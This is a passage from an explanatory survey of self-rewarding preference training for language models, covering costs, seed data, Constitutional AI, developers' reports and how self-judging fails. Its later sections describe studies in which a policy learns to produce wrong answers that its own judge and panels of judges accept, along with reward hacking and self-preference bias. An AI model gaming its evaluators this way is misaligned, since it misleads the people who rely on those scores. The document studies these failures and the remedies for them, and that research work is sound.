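| Generating while training, with four answers per question | Pythia 2.8B, summarisation | 2.5 times | Same win rate, more drift |

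In the last case, the GPU that generated the answers would otherwise have been idle half the time. Noukhovitch and colleagues used it to generate four answers instead of two and trained on the best and worst. The larger difference between the two answers let them halve the number of training steps, but the policy moved further from the initial model to reach the same win rate.

The researchers did the comparison runs themselves, and they say well-optimised software for ordinary training would probably outperform their setup. The speedups were also measured on systems that get the score from a reward model or a known answer. A model that writes long verdicts would need more of its GPUs for generation, so the gain could be quite different.

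Many developers have since adopted this idea. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* says that separating generating answers from training helps when a few answers take much longer than the others, because ordinary training has to wait for the slowest answer in a batch. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (2025) reports speedups of four times or more with a different training objective. But there is a limit to how old the answers can be. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Stable Asynchrony* that with GRPO and similar algorithms, a few outdated answers can dominate an update and make it very noisy. Their method lowers the learning rate when this happens, and it kept training stable with answers up to 128 updates old.

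### When cheap pairs are a poor bargain

Training on an existing dataset takes even less time and money because it skips generation. Based on the timings in *OPTune*, it would take 28% as long as a round with new answers. *Balancing the Budget* reports that one L40S GPU fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 examples in about an hour, which works out to less than 0.02 cents per example. That run updated only a small set of added parameters, so updating all the model's parameters would cost more.

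Training on existing preferences is cheaper than generating fresh answers, but it often gives a worse model. In the *TS-Align* experiments, DPO on 40,000 existing human preferences gave an average win rate of 60.4%, compared with 69.7% after two rounds with fresh answers. However, the reward models had learned from human preferences, so the better result still depended on earlier spending on human labels.

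A round costs the same whether or not it improves the model. In Zhou and colleagues' rerun of the standard recipe, only the first of the three rounds was worth paying for. Developers also have to pay for the tests that show whether a round helped. Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues skipped some planned checks in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) because GPT-4 was too expensive as an evaluator. They had considered the cheaper GPT-3.5 for labelling, but when they tested each model twice on the same 50 pairs, GPT-3.5 gave the same verdict only about 60% of the time, compared with more than 90% for GPT-4.

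Large numbers of cheap pairs can also add very little. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that adding 12 million unchecked pairs to the starting set hardly improved the reward model. Curated pairs improved it steadily, and people had fully verified fewer than 500,000 of them. The paper credits this human work with most of the gain, although the largest single improvement came from the automatic curation that followed.

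Lee and colleagues added model labels to a set of human labels. The resulting policy beat the supervised baseline 71% of the time, compared with 74% for a policy trained on the human labels alone. The difference was not statistically significant, but there was no sign that the extra labels helped.

If human labels are worth paying for, developers can try to choose the pairs that will teach the model most. In *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, Yang and colleagues had Llama 3 8B write eight answers to each question, which form 28 pairs. For each question, they picked the pair with the closest implicit rewards, then kept the half of the questions with the smallest gaps. With 5,000 labels per round, the win rate rose in all three rounds, whereas with randomly chosen pairs it rose at first and then fell.

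The model's own ranking of these close pairs was right about 55% of the time, little better than guessing, compared with 61% to 63% for pairs with large gaps. Outside labels therefore add the most information on the close pairs. This suggests having the model label the pairs with large gaps and people label the close ones, but the experiment didn't test that.

Yang and colleagues also compared ways to spread 30,000 questions over three rounds. With GPT-4 as judge, the final win rate was 13.5% when the early rounds got the most questions, 13.1% when all rounds got the same number and 12.1% when the last round got the most. The differences are small, but an early improvement benefits every later round because the better policy writes the later answers.

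PairRM labelled the pairs in this study in place of people. The researchers assumed that every label cost the same, though they acknowledge that real pairs differ in difficulty. People would probably take longer over two nearly equal answers and disagree about them more often, which would reduce the advantage.

Muldrew and colleagues used the opposite rule and chose the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward, because DPO corrects confident mistakes most strongly. Their models had about 800 million parameters, and they bought labels from GPT-4 in batches of 128. On film reviews, training on 512 chosen pairs gave a win rate of 87% over the starting model, almost the same as the 88% from 768 random pairs. On summaries, 512 chosen pairs gave 60% and 512 random pairs gave 56%.

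The two studies may conflict because they began at different stages. Muldrew and colleagues started without any preference labels, when a model is often confidently wrong. Yang and colleagues started after training on 10,000 labelled pairs, when a confident ranking is more often right and labelling it teaches the model less. Both rules may help little with newer models, since *Random Is Hard to Beat* found little advantage over random selection.

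Choosing pairs also takes computing time. For each batch of 128 labels on film reviews, Muldrew and colleagues generated two answers to each of 4,000 questions, or about 62 answers per label. At the cost per answer in the worked example, that would add about 7 cents to the cost of each label. The extra expense is easy to justify if a label costs a dollar, but not if it costs a cent.

Another approach is to get more preference pairs from the time people spend reading answers. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, annotators compared two answers and also marked the passages they liked and disliked. Each task took 455 seconds, 9% longer than the comparison alone. Each disliked passage yielded a synthetic pair, so one task produced about 10 pairs instead of one. At $12 an hour, the annotator's time would cost about 15 cents per pair.

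## What outside supervision remains?

Even when nobody labels its preference pairs, a self-training system can depend on human judgement through its starting model, its questions, its judge and the tests used to decide when to stop. The table shows where these inputs come from in four systems from earlier sections.

| Input | Yuan and colleagues | Kim and colleagues | Dong and colleagues | *J-Zero* |
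|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed examples | 3,200 human-written answers | 2,000 preference pairs with GPT-4's labels | 18,000 answers from GPT-4 Turbo | None |
| New questions | Llama 2-Chat 70B | The UltraFeedback dataset | The model itself, after training on seed questions | The model itself |
| Ability to judge | 1,630 judgements that match human rankings | The seed pairs | An improver that learned from the seed answers | A reward model that learned from 26 million pairs |
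| Filtering | Wording rules for questions, and no pair when scores tie | The model's own estimate of which labels are doubtful | PairRM or ArmoRM | The reward model's scores |
| When to stop | Claude 2's comparisons of saved copies | After three rounds | Checks against seed answers | Benchmark scores |

The least visible human contribution to Yuan and colleagues' system comes through its questions. They were written by Llama 2-Chat, which had been trained on more than a million human annotations. Those annotations influenced which questions the policy was trained on, though not which answers it learned to prefer.

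Like the developers of DICE, two other groups misdescribe UltraFeedback's labels. Kim and colleagues call their 2,000 pairs human-labelled, and Dong and colleagues list UltraFeedback under "manual collection" while noting that GPT-4 supplied its preferences. *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) reports that four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answered each question. GPT-4 then rated all of the answers, about 256,000 in total, for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, with no human raters.

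GPT-4's ratings do reflect human preferences to some extent. *UltraFeedback* (2023) reports that a reward model trained on these ratings was, on average across four sets of human comparisons, over 6 percentage points more accurate than other open reward models. But a system that starts from GPT-4's labels and then does well on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 Turbo is the judge, may partly have learned to produce responses that GPT-4 rates highly.

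Filters can also bring in outside supervision through their own training data. ArmoRM is a separate reward model built on Llama 3, although Dong and colleagues describe it as "Llama3 itself". According to *Skywork-Reward-V2*, ArmoRM's developers trained it on preference data from eight sources.

### The reward model behind "zero data"

*J-Zero*, whose full title describes self-improvement "from zero data", uses no outside questions or answers in its training loop. However, its judge starts as Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, and most of J-Zero's gains come from this reward model. Much of what J-Zero learned therefore comes indirectly from the data used to train the reward model.

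The company Skywork AI collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million of them. The work began with a cycle that it repeated eight times:

1. Annotators checked a set of pairs. They could use search engines and language models, but they had to make the final decision themselves.
2. The developers trained a reward model on model-labelled pairs and tested it on the human-checked ones. They then searched the collection for pairs similar to those it got wrong or was unsure about. A wrong verdict brought in eight similar pairs, while a correct one with 75% confidence brought in two.
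3. Several language models labelled the new pairs by vote, with similar human-checked pairs in the prompt as examples.

This produced about a million pairs. The developers curated the rest automatically, using the resulting reward model, a second reward model trained only on human-checked pairs, and more labels from language models.

The same study also measured how much each kind of curation raised the reward model's average benchmark score. Curation by language models without human examples added 0.1 points, while annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers added 0.4. Annotators added 1.1 points when they also had notes, drafted by a language model, on what a good answer to that question needed. They added 3.2 points with the full procedure, which included search engines and other tools. Most of the benefit therefore came from careful checking, and human labels were not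 automatically better.

Fully automatic curation didn't give the developers satisfactory results. They couldn't afford to try the strongest reasoning models of 2025 as labellers, so newer models might do better. But annotators helped to build the judge that J-Zero uses, so "zero data" describes only its training loop.

### How small can the seed set be?

Kim and colleagues tested seed sets of four sizes with Mistral 7B. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval, where the model started at 7.6%.

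| Seed pairs | After DPO on the seeds | After two self-labelled rounds | Added by the rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 500 | 7.9% | 10.4% | 2.5 points |
| About 1,000 | 7.7% | 12.4% | 4.7 points |
| 2,000 | 9.0% | 16.2% | 7.2 points |
| About 6,000 | 11.4% | 18.5% | 7.1 points |

More seed pairs gave a better starting point. Up to 2,000 pairs, they also increased the gains from the self-labelled rounds, as expected, since the model learns to judge from the seeds. Beyond 2,000, those gains stopped growing. The exact threshold is uncertain because three random samples of 2,000 pairs led to 16.2%, 13.8% and 16.4%.

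Kim and colleagues also tried the method without any seed pairs. They started from Mistral's instruction-tuned model and used its difference from the base model as the implicit reward. The win rate rose only from 10.1% to 11.6%. This reward still depended on outside supervision, because it came from what Mistral's developers had taught the model during instruction tuning.

With 2,000 seeds, the rounds improved already strong models much less. Llama 3 8B Instruct rose from 24.2% to 25.0%, and the 14-billion-parameter Phi-3 rose from 27.7% to 28.8%. A small seed set seems to help most when a model has had little preference training.

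Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stackelberg Self-Annotation*, tried to get more from the same amount of seed data. They also used 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs, which they too call human-labelled, and ran three rounds with 8,000, 20,000 and 30,000 questions. In each round, the current policy ranked its own answers to make the new pairs.

The method adds an imaginary opponent that makes the preference data a little worse before each update. The policy and this opponent play a Stackelberg game, in which the policy moves first and the opponent responds. The opponent shifts the DPO margins in whatever way raises the loss most, but the average shift can't exceed a limit $\epsilon$. With two pairs and $\epsilon = 0.01$, it could lower both margins by 0.01 or one of them by 0.02. Training against this worst case should make the policy less sensitive to wrong labels.

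The theory gives less support for this than it first appears to. Chu and colleagues show that when the opponent can move margins anywhere, the worst-case loss is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log \sigma(m_i) + \epsilon$$

where $m_i$ is the margin of pair $i$ and $N$ is the number of pairs. This is the ordinary DPO loss plus a constant. A constant doesn't change which policy has the lowest loss, so training against this opponent would be the same as ordinary DPO. Any benefit has to come from the practical version, which keeps the margins within a range and replaces the curved loss with a few straight lines. As a result, some pairs count more than others.

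This version raised Mistral 7B's length-controlled win rate to 24.4%, compared with 15.4% for Kim and colleagues' full method. Without the opponent, Mistral reached 19.8%, so the opponent accounts for only about half of the lead over Kim and colleagues' method. Llama 3 8B reached 33.3%. But Mistral's MT-Bench score was slightly lower than after DPO on the seeds (6.68 versus 6.81).

Chu and colleagues then swapped the labels on a quarter of the seed pairs. Mistral's win rate fell from 26.9% to 19.7%, while Llama 3's rose from 33.3% to 43.7%. Chu and colleagues suggest that the wrong labels kept Llama 3 from overfitting to the small seed set. It seems at least as likely that results vary a lot from run to run, since their tables give both 24.4% and 26.9% for Mistral with correct labels. The test is therefore weak evidence about how accurate the seed labels need to be.

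Two thousand pairs can evidently be enough to start the process on a model of this size, but they are only the last part of the supervision. The Mistral model had already been trained on the OpenAI-generated dialogues in UltraChat.

### Writing principles instead of labels

People can set the standard through examples, as with seed pairs, or write it down. Anthropic introduced the written approach in 2022 as Constitutional AI. The "constitution" is a short list of principles in ordinary language, such as an instruction to choose the less harmful answer.

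The method has two stages. In the first, a model that already follows instructions receives requests designed to provoke harmful answers. Suppose someone asks how to read a neighbour's email, and the model explains how. The model then receives a principle, uses it to criticise the answer, and writes a new version that declines and mentions the neighbour's privacy. Fine-tuning on the revised answers makes the model more likely to respond that way from the start.

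In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each request. A language model reads both answers and one of the principles, then picks the answer that fits the principle better. These choices train a reward model, which then guides reinforcement learning.

The principles replaced human labels only for harmlessness. People still compared answers for helpfulness and wrote many of the provocative requests. Later work on the method also relied on paid workers. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) credits the staff and workers of Surge AI, a data-labelling company, for most of its data.

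A principle has much more influence than a label. If a principle is badly worded, or the model misunderstands it, the same mistake can affect every pair the model judges by it, whereas an annotator's mistake on a label affects only one pair.

### What the developers of released models report

Several developers of large open-weight models now train them with reinforcement learning, using each model's own judgements as the reward on tasks where no program can check the answer. They don't use the full procedure of Yuan and colleagues, in which the model also writes its own questions and is trained with DPO in a few long rounds.

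The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes an early version of this training. Outside tools checked the answers to some coding and mathematics tasks. For more general requests, DeepSeek followed Constitutional AI, using the model's own votes on the answers as feedback. The company credits this feedback with significantly improving results in subjective evaluations but doesn't say by how much.

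Kimi K2, which Moonshot AI released in 2025, first learns to judge from public and in-house preference datasets. During reinforcement learning it compares its own answers in pairs, using three kinds of written criteria, or rubrics. Some state the assistant's general values, some are meant to prevent reward hacking, and Moonshot's staff write others for particular kinds of request. Training also updates the judge on tasks with checkable results, in the hope that getting better at recognising correct solutions will also make it better at judging essays.

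An experiment with a much smaller model gives some support for training a judge on known results. In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026), a policy with 4 billion parameters writes a rubric for each part of a task and scores its own attempts. Without special training, it succeeded on 72.3% of tasks, compared with 73.1% when a much stronger Kimi model wrote the rubrics and did the scoring. After the policy was trained to write rubrics whose scores matched verified outcomes, its success rate rose to 74.8%. This training removed the need for the stronger judge but required tasks whose outcomes could be verified.

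Moonshot has since extended the approach to agents that write code, search the web and produce documents. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes using language models as judges, called generative reward models, to add finer distinctions to the checkable rewards. These judges assess qualities such as helpfulness, level of detail and the appearance of the finished product. Moonshot uses several alternative rubrics to make reward hacking harder. The report doesn't make clear whether the judge is the policy itself or a separate model. People still contribute to the supervised fine-tuning data, along with earlier Kimi models. Moonshot disclosed neither the training data nor the methods for the later Kimi K2.6.

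StepFun, another Chinese developer, makes the judge from an earlier stage of the same model. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes fine-tuning a copy of the company's supervised model on curated preference pairs. The copy then compares each new answer with a fixed reference answer, and a penalty keeps answers from growing too long. Programs check logic, instruction following and code. For science and mathematics, StepFun uses a model verifier instead of a standard answer-checking program, because the model verifier led to scores 2% higher on average in its tests.

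DeepSeek went furthest in reducing outside supervision with *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Programs and test cases still check the easily verified tasks. For the rest, the policy itself judges the answers using rubrics, so the company no longer trains a separate reward model to give numerical scores. Reinforcement learning improves both the policy's judging and its answering. DeepSeek says this takes "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations" but gives no number. The annotations presumably show the judge which verdicts are right, though DeepSeek doesn't explain this step.

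DeepSeek first trains separate specialist models in this way. The final model then learns to imitate the specialists on its own answers, a technique called on-policy distillation. So the released model gets some of its preferences from the specialists, which were trained partly on their own judgements.

### Has human influence moved or faded?

Supporters of these methods can argue that people now work where they make the most difference, because someone who writes a rubric influences thousands of preference pairs rather than labeling one at a time. Skywork's annotators were far more useful when they checked facts and followed guidelines than when they just picked an answer. Written standards are also easier to discuss and object to than the standard implied by a million labels, which hardly anyone can work out.

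Critics can reply that human influence has become weaker and harder to trace. If J-Zero's answerer develops an odd preference, the cause could lie in any of more than 40 public sources, the language models that relabelled them, the notes a model drafted for the annotators, or the underlying Llama model. Researchers already lose track of where labels came from after a single step, as shown by the papers that describe GPT-4's labels as human.

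The optimistic account fits Kimi K2 fairly well, because staff write its rubrics and known results help correct its judge. It fits much less well when supervision comes from a downloaded reward model or someone else's dataset, as it does in most of the academic systems. Even a carefully written rubric leaves a lot to the judge model, whose interpretation of a phrase like "appropriate level of detail" comes from earlier training. A program can expose a bad judge in mathematics, but developers still have to compare the judge's verdicts on essays or letters of condolence with those of people.

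## What happens when the model's preferences are wrong?

A wrong preference pair can make both the model's answers and its judgments worse. Suppose a model judges its own answers to the onion question and picks a confident one that recommends a useless remedy. DPO makes that kind of answer more likely, so more of the next round's answers recommend the remedy. This would happen even if the judge never changed. But the judge and the policy share the same parameters, so the update may also make the judge more likely to pick answers that recommend it.

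### Biases that training can amplify

The most damaging mistakes push many labels in the same direction, as a preference for long answers does. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 medical questions from doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question. Answers twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average, after the researchers controlled for which model wrote them. Some long answers may deserve the higher rank because they are more complete. A review by doctors that could settle this was still unfinished.

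Preference training passes the bias towards longer answers on to the policy. In *BA-DPO* (2026), ordinary DPO on human-labelled pairs made answers 96 tokens longer for a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 68 tokens longer for one with 8 billion. One existing correction removed 77% to 89% of the increase but left the policy with a slight preference for shorter answers. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), fixing a single bias can push training towards others if the reward model relies on several misleading features.

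Judges often favour their own answers too. Ansari and colleagues compared the rank each of eight models gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. A model that ranked its answer second when the others ranked it fourth on average would have a bias of two places. All eight favoured themselves, by 1.22 places on average. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Hiding the models' names did not reduce the bias, which was slightly larger than when the names were visible.

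Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found more mixed results in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, which looked only at pairs of answers that two other models had scored almost equally. Of 20 judges, 8 favoured their own answers, 9 favoured other models' answers and 3 showed almost no bias. Stronger models were not reliably less biased. Having a judge compare accuracy, clarity and three other qualities separately reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

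The two studies used different models and baselines, and the baseline matters a lot. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a judge that wrongly prefers its own answer to a hard question might have made the same mistake about another model's answer.

In self-rewarding training, the model that judges a pair of answers also wrote both, so a preference for its own work can't directly decide between them. That preference could still make the model rate all its answers too generously, or favour the answer most typical of it. But the bias isn't fully explained by how familiar an answer seems to the judge. When *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared only the answers that each judge found most predictable, judges still favoured their own, clearly on a coding test and barely on a medical one.

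### How wrong answers become more convincing

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* examines a judge that accepts too many wrong answers. Qwen3 4B solves school math problems from GSM8K, then judges its own solutions without seeing the correct answers. Each preference pair combines a solution it accepted with one it rejected. A hidden check compares its final answers with the correct ones only to measure progress. The model must reply in a short fixed format with its reasoning mode off, which keeps its accuracy low and leaves many wrong answers to study.

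Training raised the judge's pass rate from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy stayed near 0.20. In a longer, five-round test, the pass rate remained around 0.9 and accuracy still did not clearly improve. In a control run that rewarded correct results instead of the judge's approval, the difference between pass rate and accuracy hardly changed, and accuracy rose by three percentage points. The inflated scores therefore came from the judge's verdicts, not from DPO itself.

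The study also had the original judge grade wrong answers from before and after training, to separate changes in the answers from changes in the judge. It accepted 65% of the earlier ones and 89% of the later ones, so the policy had learned to write mistakes that an unchanged judge would miss. The wrong answers that passed had become shorter on average, so a correction for length would not have caught them. They were neatly set out but contained faulty arithmetic.

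The difference between the judge's pass rate and the true accuracy is the judge–truth gap. If $a$ is the accuracy, $f$ the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and $m$ the share of right answers that it rejects, then

$$\text{gap} = (1-a)f - am \;\le\; 1-a$$

Suppose 20 of 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 19 of those and 72 of the 80 wrong ones. It accepts 91% of the answers when only 20% are right, a gap of 71 percentage points. The gap could never exceed 80 points here, because no judge can accept more than 100% of the answers. Since this limit is almost a matter of definition, how close training comes to it is more informative.

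| Model and task | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, mathematics, no reasoning | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points | 90.6% |
| Qwen3 8B, mathematics, no reasoning | 32.0% | 68.0 points | 62.0 points | 93.0% |
| Qwen3 4B, mathematics, with reasoning | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points | 54.0% |
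| Qwen3 4B, questions about common misconceptions | 89.3% | 10.7 points | −4.1 points | Not reported |

The gap was much smaller when the policy could reason, mainly because it made fewer mistakes. The judge still accepted more than half of the remaining mistakes. The gap in the last row is negative because the judge was too strict.

A second test, on programming problems, involved no training and did not restrict the model's reasoning. Qwen3 1.7B wrote 16 programs for each problem, then chose one itself. Compared with taking a single program, this increased the gap from 20 to 59 points, while the share of programs that passed the hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%. Choosing the outputs a judge scores highest can therefore inflate the judge's scores even when reasoning is unrestricted, if the policy often fails.

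### Why a panel of judges did not help

One safeguard is to accept an answer only if several models all approve it. In the study, a panel of Qwen3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B accepted 55% of the trained policy's wrong answers under this rule, even in the best of three runs.

Individually, the three judge models accepted 91%, 57% and 92% of the wrong answers. If their mistakes were independent, all three would accept about 48% ($0.91 \times 0.57 \times 0.92$). The actual figure was higher because they tended to miss the same errors. This is also a problem for majority votes and for any other rule under which an extra approval never counts against an answer.

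Training against the whole panel raised the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41% to 73%. Qwen3 14B, which took no part in the training, also accepted more of them, up from 56% to 85%, so the policy had learned to make mistakes that language models in general accept.

### Making the judge answer first

The judge accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers when it had to write down its own final answer before making any comparison. When it was just told to recompute the solution and reject it if in doubt, it still accepted 71.9%. The judge could see the policy's solution in both cases.

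If the judge works independently, it accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake. Qwen3 4B solved 93% of these problems as a judge, so it should accept at most 7% of wrong answers. When instructed to recompute the answer, it accepted 71.9%, about ten times that limit. The displayed answer evidently influenced its calculation.

The study then used a stricter version, in which the judge never saw the policy's solution, as the training reward. Across three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, and training did not change this. But the policy's accuracy stayed flat.

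In one respect, the experiment's setup makes this remedy look better than it otherwise would. The same model solved 93% of the problems as a judge but only about 20% as a policy, because the policy had to answer in the short format. A developer could let the policy reason instead.

The programming test is closer to a realistic use. When an 8-billion-parameter judge had to commit to its own solution first, the gap after choosing among 16 programs fell from 38 to 23 points. For the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, the gap rose from 59 to 64 points, because most of that judge's own solutions were wrong. Committing first works only if the judge can solve the task and compare other answers with its own. That comparison is easy when the answer is a number, but harder for something like a letter of condolence, because two good letters may have hardly a sentence in common.

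### When the judge gets worse too

Zhu and colleagues studied what training does to the judge. They define self-reward fidelity as the agreement between the model's scores and an oracle's scores on answers from the current policy:

$$\mathrm{SRF} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,1 - |o(x,y) - r(x,y)|\,\big]$$

Here $o$ is the oracle's score for answer $y$ to question $x$, and $r$ is the self-reward, both between 0 and 1. With yes-or-no verdicts, fidelity is the share of answers on which the model and the oracle agree. If a model labels 100 of its answers as safe or unsafe and the oracle agrees on 85, fidelity is 85%. CREAM's consistency measure compares two versions of the same model and needs no oracle.

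Fidelity can fall even when the judge stays the same, because the policy may start writing answers that are harder to judge. In the mathematics experiment without reasoning, the published error rates imply that fidelity fell from about 48% to 27%.

In their main experiment, Zhu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on safety questions for three rounds, with GPT-5 as the oracle. At the start, GPT-5 approved 89.9% of the model's answers, and fidelity was 84.8%. They then lowered fidelity by reversing some of the correct labels in the first round only. In a control, the policy continued to learn while a frozen copy of the original model judged the later rounds. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of answers that GPT-5 approved.

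| Fidelity of the first round's labels | Change over three rounds | Change after the first round, self-judged | Change after the first round, frozen judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84.8% (no labels reversed) | +2.3 | Not reported | Not reported |
| 80.6% | +0.3 | −1.6 | −0.1 to 0 |
| 76.3% | −6.1 | −7.2 | −0.1 to 0 |
| 72.1% | −13.3 | −12.8 | −0.1 |
| 17.0% | −78.3 | −48.8 | −6.0 |

Training went from improving answers to making them worse as fidelity fell from about 81% to 72%. At 72.1%, the round with the reversed labels lowered answer quality by only about half a point. Over the next two rounds, quality fell another 12.8 points when the model judged itself, compared with 0.1 when the frozen copy judged. Nearly all the damage therefore came from the changing judge rather than directly from the wrong labels.

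Shared parameters can explain this. A small training update changes the judge's loss, a measure of its errors, by approximately

$$-\eta\; g_{\text{judge}} \cdot g_{\text{answer}}$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the update. The vector $g_{\text{answer}}$ is the gradient used to train the answers, and $g_{\text{judge}}$ is the gradient that would train the judge correctly. When the two point in broadly the same direction, their product is positive and better answers come with better judging. Wrong labels can turn the answer gradient far enough to make the product negative, and the same update then makes the judge worse. Zhu and colleagues prove this for a single small update. They don't prove that repeated rounds must lead to collapse.

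A model can also get worse when nobody deliberately reverses its labels. On the ordinary safety questions, Llama 3.2 3B fell from 88.6% to 45.4% in three rounds. It wrote good answers at the start but judged them poorly, with a fidelity of 71.8%. When the researchers corrected at least 30% of its wrong labels, it improved for a round or two instead. Qwen3 4B, only slightly larger, improved on the same data, so size alone doesn't determine the outcome.

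Zhu and colleagues found that changing only the training questions can cause a collapse, even in models that improve on ordinary data.

These declines are compatible with the theory of Fu and colleagues, even though they describe repeated rounds as a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its own biases. Their guarantee is about confidence rather than correctness, and it doesn't cover a judge whose written verdicts become less accurate.

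### Protecting the judge from the policy's training

The frozen-judge control is itself a possible remedy, but a frozen judge can't improve. Zhu and colleagues propose a method that lets the judge change more slowly. They take 16 questions with answers from the initial model and calculate which changes to the parameters would most directly affect the verdicts on them. During training, they remove half of each update's movement in those directions:

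$$\Delta' = \Delta - \alpha\, Q Q^{\top} \Delta$$

The vector $\Delta$ is the planned update. The matrix $Q$ contains the directions that affect the verdicts, $QQ^{\top}\Delta$ is the part of the update that lies along them, and $\alpha$ is the share of that part to remove, here 0.5. Suppose an update would move the parameters by 4 units in a direction that doesn't affect the verdicts and by 2 units in one that does. The method keeps the 4 units and reduces the 2 to 1. The researchers recalculate the directions at the start of each round.

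This projection raised Llama 3.2 3B's final result on the ordinary questions from 45.4% to 84.4%, preventing most of the decline from its starting point of 88.6%. It also raised the model's fidelity from 44.4% to 67.9%. For the three models that improved without it, projection lowered the final result by only 0.2 to 0.3 points. It made each round take 2.4% longer and increased peak GPU memory from 66 to 70 gigabytes. Ordinary computer memory use rose from 2 to 15 gigabytes.

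Projection cannot distinguish helpful changes in the judge from harmful ones. In Llama 3.1 8B's ordinary training, 45% of what it removed would have improved the judge and 40% would have made it worse. The effect of the rest was unclear. When altered questions were driving the model towards collapse, 76% of what projection removed was harmful, so the method is most useful when the judge is already at risk.

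A frozen judge sometimes does better than projection. On one set of altered questions, Llama 3.1 8B finished at 87.7% with a frozen judge, 85.2% with projection and 74.5% with neither. Qwen2.5 7B did better with projection, at 81.7%, than with a frozen judge, at 79.4%. These results come from single runs, so they don't establish which method is better in general.

A separate reward model doesn't remove the problem if developers keep retraining it on the policy's answers. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) describes how a policy favours answers that the reward model overrates. Those answers then fill the reward model's next training set, and retraining can reinforce its errors. In the paper's small simulations, this reinforcement was especially likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true preferences.

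One remedy adjusts an answer's score for how retraining is likely to change that score, which penalises answers that the reward model currently overrates. In tests on Llama 3.2 1B, the corrected policy had access to the true labels and won 63% of the comparisons with ordinary training that weren't ties. The practical version, which estimates the correction from the reward model's last two versions, won 55%. Almost half of its comparisons were ties, so the benefit was small.

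### What each remedy needs

| Remedy | What it needs | Main result | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge commits to an answer first | A judge that can solve the task, and answers it can match | Wrong answers accepted: 1.2% instead of 71.9% | Open-ended tasks, and problems the judge can't solve |
| Frozen judge | A stored copy of the original model | Further loss of 0.1 points instead of 12.8 | Errors the original judge already makes |
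| Projection | 16 questions with answers, and more memory | Small model ends at 84.4% instead of 45.4% | Errors the judge already makes, and some lost improvement |
| Correction for retraining | A reward model that developers retrain between rounds | Wins 55% of decided comparisons | Most of the benefit available with true labels |

Freezing or projection keeps a fairly good judge from getting worse, but neither improves a bad one. In the mathematics experiment, the original judge accepted more and more wrong answers as the policy changed, so a frozen copy would have accepted them too. Committing first addresses this weakness directly. A developer could combine it with projection, though neither study tried this.

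Other methods limit the damage by using labels that don't depend on the current judge. DICE reuses older preference pairs, and J-Zero makes pairs whose ranking is fixed in advance. CREAM only softens the model's own labels, and in Zhu and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.2 3B still fell to 56.4% on ordinary questions with this method.

Developers can also check fidelity between rounds with a small number of outside labels. For one trained version of Llama 3.1 8B, the full evaluation gave a fidelity of 91.1%. Estimates from 32 labels averaged 90.5%, with a standard deviation of 3.0 points. With 256 labels, the standard deviation fell to 1.1 points. Thirty-two labels are enough to distinguish a healthy run from one at 74%, but too few to show exactly where a model falls in the range where improvement turns into decline. That range also varies by model and task, so developers can't treat 80% as a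 general safety limit.

A stalled benchmark score is a less reliable warning than falling fidelity that the model's preferences are wrong, because training can also stall for other reasons. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) describes one, which is that the chosen and rejected answers become too similar.

### Would stronger models avoid these failures?

The 74-point gap on school mathematics depends on an artificial restriction, and current models would solve nearly all of those problems. But the restriction matters only because it produces wrong answers, and a hard enough task also produces them. When Ministral 3 8B chose among 16 of its own solutions on 30 competition problems, the gap reached 35 points. That result is rough because about a fifth of the solutions were cut off and almost a third had no readable final answer.

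Even weak models don't always fail in this way. In the mathematics experiment with Gemma 3 12B, the judge's pass rate rose sharply in three of five runs and not at all in the other two. Llama 3.1 8B showed a weaker effect, probably because it was a strict judge, initially accepting only 13% of its own wrong answers.

The experiments with reversed labels are also artificial, but the decline of Llama 3.2 3B on ordinary questions is not. A stronger model would probably judge the same safety questions well enough to avoid that decline, but its fidelity could be just as low on questions near the limit of its ability. Zhu and colleagues tested only models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, so their experiments can't show whether a stronger model would then decline as steeply.

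Strong models can also favor their own answers. In Ansari and colleagues' study, the two OpenAI models showed the largest bias, and the smaller Qwen model, whose answers ranked last, showed the least. The models ranked finished answers but were not trained on those rankings, so the study doesn't show whether repeated training would increase the bias.
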